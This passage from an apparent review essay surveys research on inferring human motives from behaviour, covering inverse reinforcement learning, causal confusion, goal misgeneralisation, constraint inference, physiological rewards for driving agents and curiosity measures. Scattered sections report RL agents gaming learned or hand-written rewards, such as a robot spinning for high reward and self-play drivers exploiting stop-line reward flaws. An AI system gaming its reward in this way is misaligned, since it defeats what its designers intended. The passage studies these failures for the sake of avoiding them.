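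A simpler reward, a weighted sum of features such as ice thickness and distance to the destination, was the worst at predicting the navigators' next moves and at training new agents. But when the researchers computed complete routes from each reward, the simple one produced the most realistic routes, while the AIRL rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. A reward can evidently get a ship to port without capturing how a navigator would take it there. The retraining test measured arrivals, so it doesn't show whether the new agents shared the navigators' caution about ice.

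In the study, most of the differences in how vessels behaved came from the routes and conditions they faced, and giving each vessel its own hidden description made predictions worse. An algorithm could easily mistake such differences for motives, for example by inferring that some captains were bolder than others.

### More training, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues investigated why retraining fails. They learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A program used the true reward to pick the better of two short clips, and they trained a network to produce a reward that agreed with these choices. The clips came from an agent that was training on the learned reward at the same time.

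McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons on the half-cheetah task, which involves running. Its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but fresh agents trained on the finished reward ran worse. The researchers suggest that a well-practised agent produces clips almost entirely of good running, so the reward network learns little about the stages between falling over and running, which a fresh agent has to pass through. Expert demonstrations could have the same problem because they seldom show anyone learning from scratch, although the researchers did not test this. They found no significant effect of extra practice in small grid worlds.

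In one of those grid worlds, the learned reward failed in another way. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely left that room, so there was little data about the other one, and the reward network sometimes gave the other room a high value by chance. Some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced these chance errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference appeared only when new agents were trained.

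*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward and learns only a correction to it. In one task, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The written reward puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, so an agent trained on it saves money at the expense of the patient's health. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few expert demonstrations. Where the written reward ranks the two wrongly, the correction mostly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

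New agents trained on the repaired rewards reached near-optimal performance in the insulin task, a traffic task and a task about pandemic restrictions. With further training, performance held steady in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but the insulin agents got worse after much longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new agents for about as many steps as the repair itself used. This is sensible engineering advice, but it means that the reward can substitute for concern about the patient only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The researchers also simulated the preferences from the true reward, so real doctors' judgements might produce a less reliable repair.

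### What a learned reward responds to

A reward can also pass the retraining test for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from examples of expert play, which should be easier than inferring it from behaviour. They measured which parts of the image affected each network's output, then tested their guesses with altered images.

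In a grid world, the agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block, which hid the block from view. The network had learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible. Its output was close to 1 when the researchers erased the block, although the agent had not reached it, and close to 0 when they added a second block, even with the agent on one of the two. Agents trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, including in a new version of the grid with two goals. The researchers point out that the difference would show if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go to it.

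In the video game *Seaquest*, the network responded mainly to the score display. In *Breakout*, it responded to the ball, because that game updates its score one step too late to be useful. Removing the score made the *Seaquest* reward much noisier, but an agent trained on this noisier reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. A failed retraining test is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but passing shows only that the reward works in the environments tried so far.

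### Learning a correlate of the motive

Mistakes like these happen when a machine learns something that accompanies what the demonstrator cares about, instead of the thing itself. Researchers call it causal confusion when a system treats such a correlate as the cause of the demonstrator's actions.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy cloned from images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road it never starts braking for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

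De Haan and colleagues tested this idea in *Pong* by displaying the demonstrator's previous action as a small number on the screen. Policies given the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better but had nearly twice as many collisions as one without it.

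De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene on the inputs. If someone switches the dashboard light on by hand and the driver doesn't brake, the light isn't her reason for braking. They trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They found the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in situations where versions of the network disagreed, or by letting the versions act and seeing which earned the most reward. This needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

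Learned rewards can reflect the same confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for three simulated robot tasks, using more than 52,000 comparisons for each. A program again judged the comparisons.

| Task | Correct predictions of new comparisons | Success of an agent trained on the learned reward | Success of an agent trained on the true reward |
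|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. In nearly every comparison, the better example had the spoon further towards the head, so the network learned to reward that instead of closeness to the mouth. An agent trained on this reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

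Tien and colleagues found that the fault lay in the learned rewards, which scored these failures above competent behaviour, and not in the agents' training. The spinning robot scored 45.0 on average, while one that reached for the target scored 3.4. Results improved greatly when the researchers removed inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints. But a designer has to know what the judge cares about to choose which inputs to remove.

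### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even with a perfect reward, an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin did. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe agents that remain competent in a new environment but appear to pursue a different goal from the one they were trained on. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and CoinRun was their first example. The agent learns to pursue something that only correlates with the intended goal even though the reward is correct, whereas in the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues studied, the learned reward itself rewards the correlate.

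In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent behaved as if it valued keys for their own sake. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

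More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find the coin anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that a few such levels are not always enough. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. If only 1% of levels do, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the reward, which is too little for training to correct reliably.

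Their alternative is to keep selecting levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is not in the corner, so it is trained on more of those levels. This worked in the cheese maze when only 1% of the available levels were unusual. In theory, minimising the worst regret rules out goal misgeneralisation within the range of possible levels, but the program has to estimate the best possible return. In a version of the keys-and-chests task it estimated this badly, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

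An agent could therefore fail to acquire the wet-road driver's fear of injury even if the reward had captured it perfectly. If it trained only on roads with cameras, it might learn to slow down for cameras. Adding roads without cameras would help, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is also reliable in the unusual levels, which here are those roads. A reward inferred from her driving past cameras may not be reliable there, because that driving fits a fear of fines as well as it fits a fear of injury. If the reward captured the fear of fines, the new roads would train the agent to speed.

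## Safety: what careful behaviour reveals about danger

Caution is hard to learn from demonstrations because careful people rarely show what they are avoiding. If the wet-road driver skids on one trip in 10,000 and makes 500 trips a year, twenty years of recordings will contain about one skid. An algorithm meant to learn how bad skidding is will have little evidence except that she rarely skids.

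Not doing something can have many explanations. Suppose a driver never takes the harbour road home. The road may flood, it may be slower, there may be a no-entry sign, or she may not know about it. An agent that copies her will avoid the road whatever her reason. Whether it should still avoid the road on a dry day with an injured passenger depends on what her reason was.

### Shortcuts that an expert leaves alone

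An observer who knows what someone is trying to achieve can learn from the better options she passes up. If she avoids the harbour road even though it would save her ten minutes, slowness can't be the reason. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning relies on this kind of inference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow from their demonstrations. The designer supplies the task reward, such as a reward for short journeys, and the algorithm infers what is off limits. Glazer and colleagues split the reward similarly when they learned a common-sense reward.

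An agent with a known constraint solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le \delta$$

J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π, J(π, c) is its expected total cost from breaking the constraint c, and δ is the highest cost the designer will tolerate. The inverse problem is to find c from the expert's behaviour when r is known.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. An agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge because it is the quicker way to the goal. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, and an expert who knows this takes the upper one. The agent has never met the lion, but it can infer from the expert's detour that it should avoid the lower bridge.

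Their method assumes that the expert takes a route τ with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\tau)\big)}{Z}$$

if the route breaks no constraint, and never takes it otherwise. Here β measures how reliably the expert picks the best route, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose β is 1, and there is also a long way round through a ford. The rewards are −2 for the lower bridge, −4 for the upper bridge and −8 for the ford. The expert has crossed ten times, always by the upper bridge.

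| What is off limits | Chance of choosing the upper bridge once | Chance of choosing it ten times running |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| The lower bridge | 98% | 83% |
| The lower bridge and the ford | 100% | 100% |

Putting the lower bridge off limits makes a nearly impossible record likely, which is good evidence of a lion or something like it. But putting the ford off limits too improves the fit again, even though the expert had no reason to go that way. Forbidding any unused option improves the fit at least slightly, so an algorithm that optimizes only for fit will forbid everything the expert didn't do. Hussenot and colleagues' exploration bonus had a similar fault.

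Anwar and colleagues counter this by penalising prohibitions. A neural network scores each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores of the expert's steps and lowers those of the current agent's steps, while the penalty pulls all scores towards 1. The agent then retrains under the new constraint, and the cycle repeats.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a simulated ant for moving away from its starting point and put a region behind it off limits. Their method and a variant of GAIL both matched the expert, which was itself a trained agent. The researchers then gave the learned constraints to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot that had to move in a circle. Only agents with the constraint from the researchers' own method matched the expert. Agents with constraints from the GAIL variant or from a plain classifier never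 entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than an agent that was given no constraint and whose runs ended as soon as it entered that region. Staying out of the region is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what is dangerous, since an agent that hardly moves will also stay out.

An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), generates routes that are better than the demonstrator's by her own measure, such as travel time. If she chose the best safe route, each of these must be unsafe somewhere. Under the paper's assumptions, the method finds part of the unsafe region, and that part is guaranteed to be correct. However, her behaviour gives no evidence of a danger that no better route passes through. For example, we can't tell from the driver's log that a cliff is dangerous if no faster route goes over it.

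### Several tasks with the same dangers

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, used this overlap between tasks to make learned constraints less cautious. They treat the inference as a game played in rounds. In each round, an agent trains to earn as much task reward as it can under the current constraint. The algorithm then picks the constraint that penalises all the agents so far most heavily compared with the expert:

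$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i} \big[ J(\pi_i, c) - J(\pi_E, c) \big]$$

Here π_i is the agent's policy in round i and π_E is the expert's. The algorithm also adds a term that keeps the constraint stable between rounds. On the wet road, the first agent drives at full speed, so the next constraint penalises speed in the rain. The second agent slows down but cuts across a verge, so the constraint changes again.

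If the expert's true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds of this produce an agent that earns at least as much task reward as the expert and is about as safe under that constraint. As with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the algorithm may never recover the constraint itself. Kim and colleagues call recovering it a red herring on realistic problems. That is reasonable if the agent will do the same task as the expert in the same environment, but a learned constraint must be closer to the true one to carry over to new tasks.

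Demonstrations of a single task are seldom enough to show which states are dangerous. Agents in training usually try a little of everything, so the algorithm can do well by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that had ten tasks in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for every step inside one. A network trained on one route through the maze learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, although the agent never interacted with the true maze.

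Exact recovery is much harder because it requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. The constraint must also reduce each expert's reward, so ten errands that would be no quicker by the harbour road reveal nothing about the constraint. Kim and colleagues prove a weaker result that is more useful in practice. If new tasks are statistically similar to the old ones, a constraint learned from enough tasks will keep an agent about as safe as the experts on average.

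*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration based on what is still uncertain about the constraints. In simulation and on hardware, this method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

All of these methods need to know the task reward. According to Kim and colleagues, a method by Lindner and colleagues avoids this need by treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allowing only mixtures of what the demonstrators did. Such a mixture is safe on average because its expected cost is an average of the demonstrators' expected costs. Kim and colleagues object that an agent that replays old behaviour can't generalise meaningfully. This seems a little harsh because, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues explain in *Your Learned Constraint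 is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), the method mixes feature totals, so an agent can reach an allowed total by a route that nobody demonstrated. But the method still can't learn that something is safe if no mixture of the demonstrations includes it.

### Where it is too late to brake

Qadri and colleagues asked what these algorithms recover when they work perfectly. Suppose a driver crosses a forest and avoids the trees. The algorithm learns a region larger than the trees themselves, made up of every state from which that driver, in that car, could no longer avoid hitting one. Control engineers call this region the backward reachable tube.

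A driver who never hits a tree never enters a state from which hitting one is inevitable. She would drive the same way whether she aimed to avoid only the trees or those states as well, so an observer cannot tell which aim she has, however much safe driving they watch.

The region in which a collision is inevitable depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, and a car that brakes at 5 needs 40. A car that learns its constraint from the lorry's driver will treat being 45 metres from a tree at that speed as forbidden, although it could stop in time. Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with two simulated cars and about 200 demonstrations for each. The less agile car had the larger region, and the constraint inferred from its driving was larger too. They suggest that earlier studies missed the difference between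 this region and the obstacle itself because they used simulated robots so agile that the two almost coincided.

A learned constraint may therefore transfer less well than a penalty for losing grip, because it reflects both what the demonstrator was avoiding and what her vehicle could do. Qadri and colleagues propose learning from several vehicles and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them, which would come closer to marking only the trees.

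These methods therefore learn a boundary. If the boundary is "no more than 70 kilometres an hour on a wet road", an agent will stay within it even when someone guarantees that going faster can't lead to an injury or a fine. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the agent belongs with the driver who slows down out of habit, even if the person it learned from was afraid of crashing. It would come closer to sharing that person's reason if its constraint referred to crashes, but safe demonstrations are also consistent with other constraints.

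Another limitation is that Anwar and colleagues consider only absolute prohibitions, whereas most drivers would go a little faster to get an injured passenger to hospital. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros give each action a value that combines expected reward with an assessment of safety, so an agent can accept some risk for a large enough gain. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises constraint inference for requiring someone to separate the task from safety in advance. People's preferences usually reflect an unknown mixture of aims, and the paper's method is designed to learn from that mixture directly.

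Most of the evidence comes from artificial experts. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built common tests because earlier studies had relied on hand-crafted environments and manually generated demonstrations. Their experts were agents trained to obey constraints the researchers chose. Such tests have a true constraint to find, but a person's caution may not take the form of a constraint.

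### Bodies that react before the crash

When a driver takes a bend too fast without crashing, the record of her driving shows a successful turn, but her pulse may show that it was a near miss. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on such reactions. When people are startled, afraid or anxious, the body diverts blood away from the extremities, and the pulse wave at the fingertip shrinks. In one of the recordings, the pulse wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

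Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a simulated maze with a sensor on one finger. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead. Low values meant stress, and they tended to occur close to walls and in tight turns. The researchers then trained new agents on a weighted sum of a task reward r and the predicted pulse r̃:

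$$\hat r = \lambda\, r + (1 - \lambda)\, \tilde r$$

Suppose an agent can take a bend fast, with a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.3, or slowly, with a task reward of 0.5 and a predicted pulse of 0.7. With λ = 0.25, the combined reward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425 for going fast and 0.65 for going slowly, so the agent slows down. With λ = 0.9, the combined rewards are 0.75 and 0.52, so the agent goes fast.

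McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. On all three, agents learned faster with a suitable mixture of the two rewards than with either alone, and a λ of around 0.25 worked well. With much lower values, the agents stayed safe by hardly moving. When the researchers began with the pulse reward alone and reduced its weight after each run, agents learned to avoid crashes even sooner. The pulse reward also worked better than a reward for keeping away from walls, perhaps because the pulse also reflected dangers such as turning at high speed.

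A signal such as a driver's pulse contains information that her actions lack. It indicates degrees of danger even when nothing goes wrong, so an algorithm can learn from near misses. It is also involuntary, so it may show alarm even when an overconfident driver chooses to corner too fast. An algorithm trained only on her steering could not distinguish between liking the risk and misjudging it.

It is less clear that the signal reflects fear of injury. McDuff and Kapoor describe it only as an indicator of situations associated with high arousal. A driver may also tense up when she passes a police car, so her pulse alone would not distinguish fear of injury from fear of a fine. Nobody could get hurt or fined in the simulator, so something else stressed the drivers. The designers also chose λ, which determines how much the agent gives up for safety, and kept an explicit 10-point collision penalty.

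A later study gives further reason to doubt that fewer collisions are good evidence that an agent has acquired fear. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, trained a reward on people's spontaneous smiles, as a sign of positive feeling. Agents with this reward explored a larger area, and they too had fewer collisions.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used brain activity instead. Twenty people in a virtual-reality simulator followed a car that braked without warning, while electrodes recorded a brain response that typically comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising. A network learned to predict from images of the road whether this response would be strong, and was right 82% of the time. The researchers then penalised agents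 for getting into situations where the network predicted a strong response. They scored agents out of 100, combining how much of the route an agent completed with how often it crashed.

| How the agent learned | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rewards only | 16 | 45 |
| Starting from a clone of human drivers | 55 | 29 |
| Adding a reward learned from people's comparisons of video clips | 66 | 49 |
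| Adding the predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The results varied widely between runs, so the lead over the video comparisons is uncertain. However, those comparisons took about ten hours of manual work, whereas drivers produce brain signals simply by driving.

The brain signal again seems to reflect something other than fear. It was much stronger when people had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to greater mental effort. The learned part of the reward is best described as an early warning that someone finds a situation demanding. That warning is useful in training, but crashing is bad for the agents because of a separate hand-written rule that deducted 100 points for a collision, whatever the brain signal.

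### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Companies can record far more driving than any laboratory, but even their recordings may not include enough danger. An early sign of this was ChauffeurNet, a driving system described in a 2018 paper subtitled "Learning to drive by imitating the best and synthesizing the worst". Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale had to synthesize examples of the worst driving because good drivers don't supply them, and they added explicit penalties for collisions to imitation.

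*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) tested whether reinforcement learning with simple rewards makes a driving policy learned by imitation safer. The researchers trained the policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%.

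The recorded drivers presumably wanted to avoid crashing, but the cloned policy learned something closer to their habits on ordinary roads. In unfamiliar situations that required different behaviour, a simple hand-written reward improved safety more than further imitation of their caution. The study compared this reward with cloning, not with a reward inferred from the same recordings, so it doesn't show that inverse reinforcement learning would also have failed.

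Other researchers have trained driving agents without human demonstrations. In self-play, copies of one policy share a simulated road and learn by trial and error from a reward that the designers wrote. According to *SPACeR* (2025), a system called GIGAFlow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. Agents therefore don't have to learn from people how to avoid collisions. But *SPACeR* also warns that such policies can diverge from human behaviour and may be unable to coordinate safely with human drivers. Its own method rewards agents for driving in ways to which a large model of human traffic assigns high probability.

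*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. In the researchers' test scenarios, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding. They also exploited flaws in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to get out of the way. Relying on other vehicles this way is understandable in an agent trained only alongside copies of itself, but it would be dangerous among people.

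A little human data may be enough to fix such problems. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave agents a minimal reward for reaching a goal safely and added a term that kept their behaviour similar to that in 30 minutes of human driving data. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much data. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers that they had not trained on, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

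*DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over the simpler method of training a single car among recorded and rule-following vehicles.

In this recent work, the designers supply the reason not to crash, and the agent learns conventions from human driving, such as who goes first at a junction. These conventions are habits in the sense used here, and they are worth copying because other drivers expect them. This is almost the reverse of the original proposal, in which agents would learn the motive from demonstrations and nobody would have to write it down.

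### Asking about crashes that never happened

A person can also judge a crash without experiencing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that uses a model of the environment to generate hypothetical behaviour and asks the user to rate it. A reward model learns from the ratings, and the algorithm chooses new hypotheticals whose ratings are likely to be informative. It can show the driver a car leaving the road at a wet bend and learn from her rating without putting anyone at risk.

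In simulated experiments, including a navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST needed fewer questions than the methods it was compared with, and its reward models transferred well to new environments. It also detected exploitable rewards before the agent was deployed. The method is limited because the user has to rate what she sees numerically, which is harder for complicated behaviour. Its hypotheticals also have to balance realism against informativeness, because the most informative ones may be impossible.

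Hypotheticals could also help to identify motives. The driver could rate speeding at the same bend with a speed camera, without one, and with a crash barrier that makes injury impossible. This would resemble Ward and colleagues' test, with ratings in place of actions. ReQueST wasn't designed to run it, and people's ratings may not match how they drive. A driver who slows down only for cameras might still rate speeding past a school as terrible, and her rating may be the better guide for training an agent.

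## Curiosity: what people seek when they explore

Researchers can say what a safe driving agent should avoid, but it is less clear what a learned reward for curiosity should contain. Someone who turns into an unfamiliar street may want to see something new, learn how the streets connect, or have a second way home. The turn looks the same in each case, but the person's later behaviour may differ. Someone who wanted novelty has little reason to come back, while someone who wanted a second way home will use the street when the main road is blocked.

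### Novelty, information and control

Researchers have turned these three aims into formulas that a computer can apply to a record of behaviour. A common measure of novelty is entropy, which is high when someone spreads their time evenly over many states:

$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log_2 p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. A museum visitor who divides an afternoon equally among four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits, and one who stays in a single room has an entropy of 0.

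Information gain is the reduction in someone's uncertainty about the world. If θ stands for the unknown facts and D for new observations, then

$$IG = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D)$$

Suppose a visitor knows that a closed cabinet holds one of four objects, each equally likely. She gains 2 bits of information by looking inside and none by looking again. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a bonus for information gained shrinks to zero as an agent becomes certain about its environment.

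Empowerment measures how far someone's actions determine what happens next:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S', which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of choosing actions. At a crossroads with four roads to four different places, it is 2 bits. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the contrasting example of slippery ice, where an agent has low empowerment because it can't control where it ends up. Empowerment doesn't fade with familiarity, because the crossroads still has four roads on the hundredth visit.

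The three measures differ for a television showing random static. Every frame is new, so entropy is high, but a viewer soon has nothing left to learn and never has control over the picture. Some curiosity rewards make agents stop in front of such screens, a failure researchers call the noisy TV problem.

Empowerment could also explain much more than curiosity. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) suggests that it can explain why people want money and status and why they fear being hurt, since all of these affect what a person can do. On this view, the wet-road driver's fear of injury and her detour down an unfamiliar lane could come from the same drive. This breadth is appealing in a theory, but it makes a high empowerment score weak evidence of curiosity in particular.

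### What players do without a goal

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared these measures with human play in three Atari games and Minecraft. They recorded up to seven kinds of agent in each game, for about 2 billion steps in total. Some agents pursued the game's reward, some a curiosity reward, and some both. For comparison, one acted at random and one did nothing. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with an agent's similarity to human players.

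| Measure | Correlation with similarity to people | Correlation with the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| The game's reward | 0.67 | – |

Entropy and information gain predicted human-like play better than the game's own reward did. But the researchers measured similarity only by whether agents and people reached the same screens, after reducing each image to 8 × 8 squares in four shades. Even the most similar agent and the people had only 3.5% of their combined screens in common, partly because the agents played for far longer. An agent that goes almost everywhere will reach many of the same screens as people, whatever motivated the people. The researchers also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

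In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. Crafter is a simple game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Although players saw no score, the adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and the children more than 1,300. The researchers measured exploration mainly by how many milestones, such as making a pickaxe, each player reached. They also trained agents for a million steps on a reward based on either entropy or information gain.

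Adults outscored both kinds of agent on every measure of exploration. The agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Adults who reached more milestones also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, the link was clear only for entropy and empowerment. Children tried as many different things as adults, but fewer of those things worked. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), found no significant link between information gain and milestones even among adults, so that result may depend on details of the analysis.

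These correlations don't show what the players wanted. A player who makes a pickaxe has reached a new state and can now do new things with stone, so her entropy and empowerment tend to rise even if she only wanted to own every tool. The children's remarks suggest more specific aims. Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", also reached more milestones (a correlation of 0.8). Ten children is a very small sample, and keener players may talk more about goals. But if the finding holds up, children may explore partly by setting themselves small tasks, which none of the three formulas describes.

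*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) draws on far more data, from 29,493 people who played *Little Alchemy 2* online. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 elements. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Some elements are much more useful than others. A human leads to 83 further elements, but an alien leads only to a UFO. The researchers measured an element's empowerment by the number of further elements it leads to. They compared empowerment with uncertainty, which was higher for elements that a player had seldom used.

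Researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Empowerment predicted players' choices better than uncertainty did, with regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22 respectively. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making elements that led to many others.

Some of this effect may only reflect players' wish for combinations to work, since a failed combination produces nothing and so has no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues checked this by comparing successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed alternatives. With a slightly different measure of empowerment, the coefficient was then much smaller, at 0.08, but still reliably above zero. Players had a stronger tendency to reuse the elements they had just used, with a coefficient of 1.76. This had little to do with curiosity and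 arose partly because the game leaves those elements in the play area. An algorithm without information about the screen layout could misclassify this tendency as a preference.

The researchers then ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying rules. In one, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Froint". Empowerment predicted choices in the ordinary version (0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). Brändle and colleagues conclude that removing the meanings eliminated the drive for empowerment. But players of the scrambled version may have wanted empowering elements just as much but been unable to guess which combinations would make them. In that case, players had the same reward function in both versions and only their beliefs differed. An algorithm that ignored those beliefs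 would wrongly infer that players of the scrambled version were less interested in control.

The researchers paid people in these experiments for finding new elements, while the online players received nothing. In the versions with ordinary names, both groups explored in similar ways. A record of their choices would therefore not show whether someone was playing out of curiosity or for money.

### Ten restaurants, once each

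One Crafter player said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". If that player then walked into a monster, an algorithm given only the moves would probably infer that the player was bad at the game or liked dying. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake whenever people act to find something out, because it assumes they already know what each action is worth to them.

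Suppose a woman moves to a town with ten restaurants and eats at a different one on each of her first ten nights. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality models her as choosing restaurant i with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ), where uᵢ is how much she likes it. Because she visited each restaurant once, the model fits best when all the uᵢ are equal. The algorithm therefore infers that she likes all ten equally or, if it also estimates how random her choices are, that she may be choosing at random.

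Neither conclusion explains her behaviour well. The chance that someone who picks at random each night will visit ten different restaurants in ten nights is

$$\frac{10!}{10^{10}} \approx 0.00036$$

or about 1 in 2,800. The sequence of visits is strong evidence that she is deliberately trying them all, but an algorithm that uses only the number of visits to each restaurant can't take this into account.

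She liked the seventh restaurant best and goes there on each of the next ten nights. She has now been there 11 times and to each of the other nine once. The model infers that the seventh is worth log 11, or about 2.4, more than any other. It treats the other nine as equally good, even if one of them made her ill. It also gives a 45% chance that she will go somewhere else the next night, although she has stopped exploring. If the algorithm instead assumes that she tries everything once and then returns to the best, it can infer that the seventh is her favourite and predict that she will go back. It can't rank the other nine, but it doesn't have to treat them as equal.

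A new agent trained on the reward learned from the first ten nights would have neither her taste nor her curiosity. It would get the same reward at every restaurant, so it would have no reason to try a second one. A bonus that depends on history, like the one Hussenot and colleagues learned, could reward going somewhere new. But she may not have cared about variety and may only have wanted to find a good dinner.

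### Helping someone who is still finding out

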